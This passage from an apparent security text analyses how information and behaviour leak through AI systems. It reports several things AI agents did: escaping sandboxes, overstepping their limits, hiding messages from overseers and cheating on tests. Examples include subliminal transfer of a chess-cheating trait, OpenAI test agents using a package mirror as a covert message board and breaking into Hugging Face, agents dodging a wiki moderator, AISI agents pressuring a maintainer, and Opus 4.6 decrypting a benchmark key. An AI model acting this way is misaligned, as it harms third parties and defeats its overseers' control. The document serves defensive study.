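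A person reading the numbers would find no sign of the teacher's preference, and simple software does little better. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a basic classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher model that favored pandas from those of a neutral one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sequences must still differ, or the student could not learn from them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found part of the difference in how often each number occurred. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in small models called Pythia, but only 5–36% remained in another family, OLMo. A person who noticed the unusual frequencies would still have no reason to connect them with a particular animal.

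Limiting the number of bits doesn't help much here either. Ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 such sequences can carry about a million, far more than it takes to name an animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger with single-digit numbers, which carry a third as many bits, possibly because the teacher's preference was concentrated in fewer distinct tokens. They had expected the effect to weaken.

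### How the trait gets through

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect to the models' internal activations, the values that pass between a model's layers. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats when the subject is animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals too. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was generating numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

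The link between liking cats and choosing certain numbers is mostly an accident of one model's internal structure, so a different model should not pick up the trait. This agrees with the original experiments. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

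Tang and colleagues later found that this barrier is incomplete. They compared Pythia models of the same size that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When both the starting weights and data order differed, these figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. Some transfer remained even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Using a different base model for the student therefore greatly reduces the risk but can't guarantee that no trait will pass.

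Researchers also disagree about the conditions for transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect peaked at an intermediate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every setting. When they tuned the rate separately for each setting, the effect was strongest with the fewest added weights. Training all the weights on 25,800 examples transferred almost none of the preference (the student named the cat 3% of the time), but training them on 500,000 examples transferred it strongly. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes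 it much easier.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding still holds. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left those instructions out. A test that omits the training instructions could therefore easily miss a hidden trait.

Traits more serious than a fondness for cats can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a computer chess game and had it generate number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a much narrower channel. The student wrote its own texts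 and learned only from a judge model's scores for them, but it still acquired the trait in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups.

Filtering is harder still because the effect of a set of examples can depend on what else is in the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in four clean examples for every bad one, the rate rose to 16% under that instruction but stayed the same under an ordinary one. A test of the bad examples alone would therefore have suggested that they were nearly harmless.

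The number filter in these experiments worked as designed, and only numbers reached the student, but those numbers could still carry a preference. A developer who wants to rule this out has to control where training data comes from and treat an untrusted model's output as untrusted, however harmless it looks. Information-flow labels apply the same principle to an agent's inputs.

### Encrypted traffic and shared batches

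Information can also leak from an AI service through the way it delivers or computes its answers. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the contents of each piece but not its size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, showed that a classifier trained on the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets can identify the topic of a user's prompt. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider, could use this method. Earlier attacks relied on other clues, such as the length of individual tokens, the total number of tokens, or delays caused by techniques that speed up the model.

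The encryption worked, but it protected only the contents. In terms of noninterference, the outsider's view O includes the size and timing of every packet, and these depend on the conversation. A complete fix is a form of Lampson's masking in which the service pads every packet to the same size, sends packets at fixed intervals, and pads whole replies so that their total length reveals nothing. This uses more bandwidth and slows replies down. Adding random padding or sending several tokens at once has less overhead but only partly hides the pattern, so an observer may still learn something.

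The other leak arose between customers of the same service. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) pointed out that some implementations limited how many tokens each expert could accept from a batch. If one user's request filled an expert's quota, the server had to handle another user's tokens differently, which could change that user's answer.

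Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately, using malicious requests to change a model's output for harmless requests in the same batch. They showed this only as a proof of concept in a toy setting and reported no attack on a real service. But the result contradicted users' natural assumption that an answer depends only on the model and their own request. A user whose answer changes with the rest of the batch may also be able to learn something about the other requests in it.

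The cause was a shared limit that engineers had introduced for efficiency. Access controls between accounts could not help because no user had opened another's data. Hayes and colleagues studied several repairs, some of which prevented the attack while others only weakened it. The general remedy is to route each request independently of the others in its batch, which may require reserving capacity that often goes unused.

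## Sandboxes and the July 2026 escape at OpenAI

Users whose requests share a batch can affect one another only slightly. An agent that writes and runs its own code could do far more harm to a shared machine and to any system that machine can connect to. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox, which usually isolates the program from the machine and limits its network traffic.

### Containers, virtual machines and egress rules

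A container gives a program its own view of the files, other programs and network connections on a machine. All the containers on the machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which keeps these views separate. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program escape its container and control the whole machine.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still controls only the simulated computer. To get out, the attacker needs a second flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation. A hypervisor usually offers a program far fewer operations than a kernel does, so there are fewer places for such a flaw.

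Neither barrier limits what a program sends over the network. A program inside a perfect virtual machine can still send a file to a stranger if the machine has an open internet connection. Egress rules address this by limiting the traffic that leaves an environment. A firewall typically enforces them by blocking any connection whose destination isn't on an approved list. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox, because a program with full control of its machine could turn off a firewall running there.

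The simplest egress rule blocks everything, but most software depends on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Even a short program that reads a spreadsheet may need a dozen. The developer can copy a fixed set of packages into the sandbox beforehand, which keeps the boundary closed, but the agent gets stuck whenever it needs a package that nobody anticipated. A package mirror is more convenient. This is an internal server that stores copies of public packages and downloads any it lacks. The sandbox's egress rules must then allow connections to the mirror, and the mirror needs a connection to the internet.

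### Transitive reach

Write an arrow from one system to another if the first can send requests to the second. With a package mirror, the arrows are

sandbox → mirror → internet

The sandbox has no direct internet access, since no arrow leads straight from it to the internet. But it has transitive reach, meaning that it can reach a service that can reach the internet. How much this matters depends on what the mirror passes on. A mirror that fetches only listed packages from one registry gives the sandbox very little access. If a user can make the mirror fetch any address, the sandbox in effect has internet access.

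Security engineers call this second case server-side request forgery, and it makes the mirror a confused deputy.

Two sandboxes can communicate in the same way, without a direct connection, if they use the same mirror and one can leave something there that the other can see.

A guarantee that covers transitive reach therefore has a larger trusted computing base than one that covers only direct connections, because it includes every service the sandbox can contact. A package server that handles many formats is much larger and harder to test than the small, fully testable checker that Anderson's panel asked for. The number of connections an auditor has to examine also multiplies with each step. If a sandbox can contact five services, and each of those can contact 20 other systems, the second step adds 100 connections.

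### How OpenAI meant its sandboxes to work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only took part in the intrusion. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, had the larger role. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks.

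Each agent had its own container, where it could use a command line and install packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately, and they varied between workloads. Some agents had no internet access, while others could get web content through a central service called WebCache. Packages came through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted itself. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through this server.

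The design relied on five controls, and an assumption behind each one turned out to be false.

| Control | Intended effect | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Agents cannot look up answers or contact outside systems | No service within their reach will contact outside systems for them |
| Package mirror | Agents can install software without any other outside contact | The server fetches only packages and keeps its users apart |
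| Shared credential | Agents can read packages | Its holders cannot leave each other files or turn it into an administrator's credential |
| Outbound rules | No unapproved traffic leaves, even from a compromised sandbox | Any request the package server sends out serves the server's own purpose |
| Alerts | Staff notice dangerous activity and stop it | Whoever receives an alert will recognise the danger |

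### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs appeared in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several Google Drive links, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files and failed, but it wrote a file to the server in the process.

On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing database file, left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for downloading packages also let them write files that the others could read.

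On 26 May agents got the server to send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then installed their own programs on the package server. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network for ways in. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

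The agents' heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found unauthorised accounts and programs on it, which showed that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

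These repairs closed one route to administrator privileges, but the rebuilt server still stood between the agents and the internet. The guarantee of no internet access therefore depended on the server having no other flaw of the kind agents had exploited in May.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the wider implications "were not yet understood" at that point. A team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the response did not know about it or see the significance of the agents' communication. The company had the information it needed to keep the tests suspended.

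### The escape

The rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. Agents got through it to the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming.

The message board returned the same day. The old board's files and the shared credential were gone after OpenAI rebuilt the server, but agents could still create directories there without the credential. They used the directory names as a covert channel for their messages.

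OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to study what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with help from a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. OpenAI had intended all of them to work in isolation. But the agents could create the directories with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and as METR understands it, nobody had designed the package server to prevent its users from communicating. The containers may have kept the agents' programs separate, but they could not stop the agents from communicating through a server they all used.

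On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same. The second agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection. It then got out by exploiting the package server. The rules had worked as written, even against an agent that controlled its machine. But they had to allow the package server's traffic, and they did not distinguish requests the server needed to make from requests an agent had induced.

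The agents escaped using zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could have repaired them. This makes the failure more understandable, but the design had no second barrier behind the package server to stop the agents if they found such a flaw. Whether the models had become more capable than the design assumed is a separate question.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Once online, agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

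The next day agents uploaded specially made datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts and applications belonging to customers of other services, including the cloud company Modal, to store files and relay traffic. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

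OpenAI first said that the models were trying to steal test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the program that would score them. Agents had already found a way to work out the flags without completing the tasks. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended weakness. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

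### Detection

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. The cause was an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the events at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours before that, agents read 956 stored secrets. They also used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine running it, an example of the container weakness described above. By the end, they had administrator control of a research cluster.

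Part of this attack needed no new flaw. Agents in another run, which used a different model, found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's design did not connect the two runs, but the server kept what the first had written.

Agents had also exploited a parser differential in the server to store their own program under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the program, and says it did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

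On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the sandbox. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, which helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

### Hugging Face's own account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It matches OpenAI's later report on how the intruder got in and how it spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had also worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous system of agents carried out the whole attack. Language models that sort through the company's security signals had helped detect it.

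Hugging Face described less damage than OpenAI did. It reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and did not mention the code repositories. It was still assessing the losses at the time, so OpenAI's longer list is probably more complete. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it publishes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

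Hugging Face had also wrongly assumed that its servers could process a stranger's dataset without running code from it, and this weakened its defences. The company closed the routes by which a dataset could run code on its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

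### Unsolved tasks and missing safeguards

Some agents misbehaved more than others. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, but METR confirms that others were impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and the research model rarely gave up. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. Agents with harder tasks probably used more of that allowance, so the figures don't show how much each condition contributed.

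OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often and had sometimes received a reward for it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and got full credit. The faulty sandboxes of May and June may therefore have helped produce a model that was harder to contain in July.

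The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous security work, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym runs with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. When OpenAI applied auto-review to records of the incident, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

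These results are good news for users of the products, but they are behavioural assurance. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, it would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent can find a flaw and publish it to the rest, though seven agents would have had far fewer partners to work with. The reduction also couldn't have helped in this test, because OpenAI had turned the safeguards off to see what the models could do. Such a test depends on its sandbox more than almost any other use of a model does.

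### The German website

In another incident, the agents were meant to have access to the web. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported on 4 September that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

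The agents had a limited time to find information on the web, and they left answers for one another on DseWiki. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator began cleaning up on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with letters near the end of the alphabet.

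The agents didn't have to break into the wiki, which accepts edits from anyone, but they did get past OpenAI's restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents' environment was supposed to allow reading from the internet but not writing to it. Willison infers that OpenAI enforced this by blocking most requests except the type that browsers use to fetch a page, on the assumption that such requests never change anything. Websites are supposed to work that way, but some old wiki software also accepts edits in this form. Whether the rule prevented writing therefore depended on software that OpenAI did not control.

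Even a stricter rule would not make reading the web one-way. Every request sends the site an address that the agent can choose. Reading the web is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and like the bill from the tax program, it carries some information out.

OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion, but there is a resemblance. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache and other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. In that case too, a service for getting content from the web let agents publish to it.

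The full extent of such activity is unclear. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the German site for weeks, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. On 10 September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteer researchers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered.

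### What OpenAI changed

In its first repairs to its research sandboxes, from 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, stopped all outgoing traffic and cut off the package server, which it later removed from that environment. JFrog has since fixed the server. Willison (2026) counts eight flaws that OpenAI is credited with finding in the notes for one release.

Agents still need packages, and some need the web, so OpenAI has also been redesigning the sandbox boundary. After the incident showed that high-risk or untrusted code needed stronger isolation from its host, OpenAI began requiring that code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This removes the shared kernel that let agents escape a container on 19 July. Because agents had also taken over a virtual machine on 9 July, OpenAI added network isolation at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so an agent that gets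 past the first layer should still have to get past the second.

The most important change is that OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another service. The old rule prohibited only direct access, which proved insufficient once agents could exploit a service that had it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can contact, so that none of them offers an easier way out. An exception remains for a service that provides cached web content to workflows that need it. The guarantee still depends on that service, but OpenAI now has fewer such services to defend.

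On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud. Network gateways and separate firewalls now enforce the limits, with controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. According to SecurityWeek, the aim is that no single compromised workload can open a route to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because later changes to the system may weaken a boundary that held in earlier tests.

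Finally, OpenAI changed its monitoring and its response to alerts. It now monitors the models' written reasoning as well as their actions during training and testing, and the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They therefore need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

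## Guarantees that assumed a less capable model

Earlier OpenAI models met the same sandbox obstacle as the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but they gave up, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. The analysis cites a disclosure in which OpenAI also noted that the flaw was not new. If this account is right, a barrier that had stopped one generation of models failed against the next.

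### Why a judgement about containment expires

The general argument has four steps:

1. When people judge a barrier adequate, they have in mind an adversary of a certain ability.
2. The model inside the barrier is a possible adversary.
3. Models tend to become more capable from one version to the next, and nobody fully knows what a new version can do before testing it.
4. So the judgement can become false even if the barrier never changes.

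Write c(B) for the least ability that is enough to get past barrier B, and a(M) for the ability of model M. The barrier is adequate if

a(M) < c(B)

Engineers usually estimate a model's ability, and the ability needed to break a barrier, only once, for the model they have at the time. When a new model replaces it, the first estimate no longer applies. The ability needed can also fall, because a published flaw is easier to exploit than one nobody has found. Ability isn't really a single number (a model may be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them), but comparing the two shows why a good barrier can stop working even if nobody changes it.

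A model's ability can affect a structural guarantee, even though the guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs, because a more capable model may break the assumptions behind it. The invoice assistant's guarantee assumed that its firewall had no flaw the agent's code could exploit. Engineers can rarely show that a firewall has no flaws, so in practice they settle for the claim that nothing inside will find one, which is less likely to be true when the model inside is more capable.

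This argument doesn't apply to guarantees that don't rely on something being too difficult for the model. For example, a choice between eight labels can carry at most three bits, however intelligent the model is. But a very capable model might find another channel, so the assumption that only the label gets out may need rechecking.

In the second premise, an adversary is anything that searches for a way past the barrier. A model may do that without being hostile, simply to finish its task. Someone who rejects the premise because the model is well behaved is relying on behavioural assurance.

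### Measuring escapes from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well models can break out of containers. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, designed the benchmark.

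The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each, a model with a command line inside a container must read a file outside it. The researchers gave every container a known weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs individual containers, and six are in the kernel. The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that escaped the container would still be confined. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

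| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The large models did well on levels 1 and 2, which include common configuration mistakes and would take a professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each solved level 3 tasks in 40% of attempts, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5.

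Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The newer model solved every task at least once, but the comparison favors it because it had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many, and five chances at each task. It failed 14 times, which implies a success rate of about 84% if it made the planned 90 attempts. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had crashed, and Marchand and colleagues attribute such crashes to the models' own exploits.

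GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5, despite being newer. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It may also have been more prone to refuse. It stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failures, and nearly half of its attempts contained refusal-like language. A low score like this is poor evidence that a barrier is adequate, because a small change in training or instructions could make the model keep trying.

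Since every container had a known flaw, these scores don't show how often a model could escape from a carefully configured and updated one. There is little other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists SandboxEscapeBench as one of only six papers on whether agents can break out of their boundaries or subvert them. Marchand and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the NCSC, which regards a virtual machine as the minimum.

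### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a sandbox escape during a behavioural test. A simulated user asked an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model found a way to get broad internet access and emailed the researcher.

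Because the user had asked for the escape, it is evidence of the model's ability but little evidence of what the model would do unasked. The model then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The escape was also limited. The model ran on a separate, better protected system, and Anthropic says the test did not show that the model could reach its own weights or any internal service. In another test, in spring 2026, outside experts put an early version in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and it found no new way out. However, they noted that its performance on their tests was still improving when it reached its token limit.

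Anthropic had begun using an early version internally on 24 February, after a special 24-hour review of its behaviour. It later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it made that decision. The worst behaviour occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests had not reproduced well. This is an example of the third premise in practice, because the people with the best access to the model found out what it could do after they had started to rely on their barriers.

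### Sudden abilities and steady gains

Anthropic's scores show that Mythos Preview improved gradually on Opus 4.6 at reproducing known software flaws, but abruptly at exploiting flaws in the web browser Firefox. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Opus 4.6 had exploited Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test on the browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could use four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The later test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox.

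Results can change abruptly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, and every one has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 36%. An engineer who had seen only the first model might reasonably have called the attack impractical.

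Persistence and scale usually grow more predictably. Marchand and colleagues found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ k + m · log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, until the rate levels off. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. A judgement that a model is contained can therefore stop being valid without any new model, if someone raises the token limit or runs more copies. AISI has also found that raising the token limits on its own tests changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve.

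This summer's incidents all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and IST asks whether this means both companies have crossed the same capability threshold. They may have, but greater persistence could explain much of the pattern. IST describes an OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish its results on the code-sharing site GitHub, even though its instructions were to post them only on Slack. A model with the same skills that gave up after ten minutes might never have found the flaw.

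Steady gains and sudden new abilities call for different precautions. Steady gains can be projected, so a developer can set a date or a token limit at which to review a barrier. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded that trend. If the doubling time were four months, a judgement made a year ago would be about models that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. A developer can't schedule reviews this way for sudden abilities, and has to test each new model before giving it more access.

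### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an evaluation in which a barrier worked but a judgement AISI had made was wrong. Agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models, on two versions of the network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

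It then found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Most came from Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who vouched for the code and pressured the maintainer, who refused it. Willison reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers more than 34 hours of this agent's activity. Agents in other runs found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases alert people had narrowly prevented it.

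Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

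Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given those settings. Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI accepts part of this, acknowledging that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone and that in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

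But AISI had tested models with open internet access before and had never seen risks of this kind so clearly. That supports the idea that the earlier judgement no longer held. Ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, a larger gap than any obvious difference in skill would account for.

Disposition seems to have mattered too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more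 often than OpenAI's previous models did.

AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default, and staff must justify it each time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A follow-up by AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

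### The encrypted answer key

A more capable model can also get past barriers other than sandboxes. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Its designers encrypted the published answers, but the key was in the benchmark's public source code, so the encryption could prevent people from seeing the answers by accident, not from reading them deliberately.

In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, a test for agents that browse the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the key and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. The threat model had not included a test-taker that could do this, although the key was in public code that test-takers could reach from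 the start.

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, warns that such behaviour undermines evaluations. In this case, Anthropic found 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The larger worry is that other tests may have similar leaks that nobody has looked for. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

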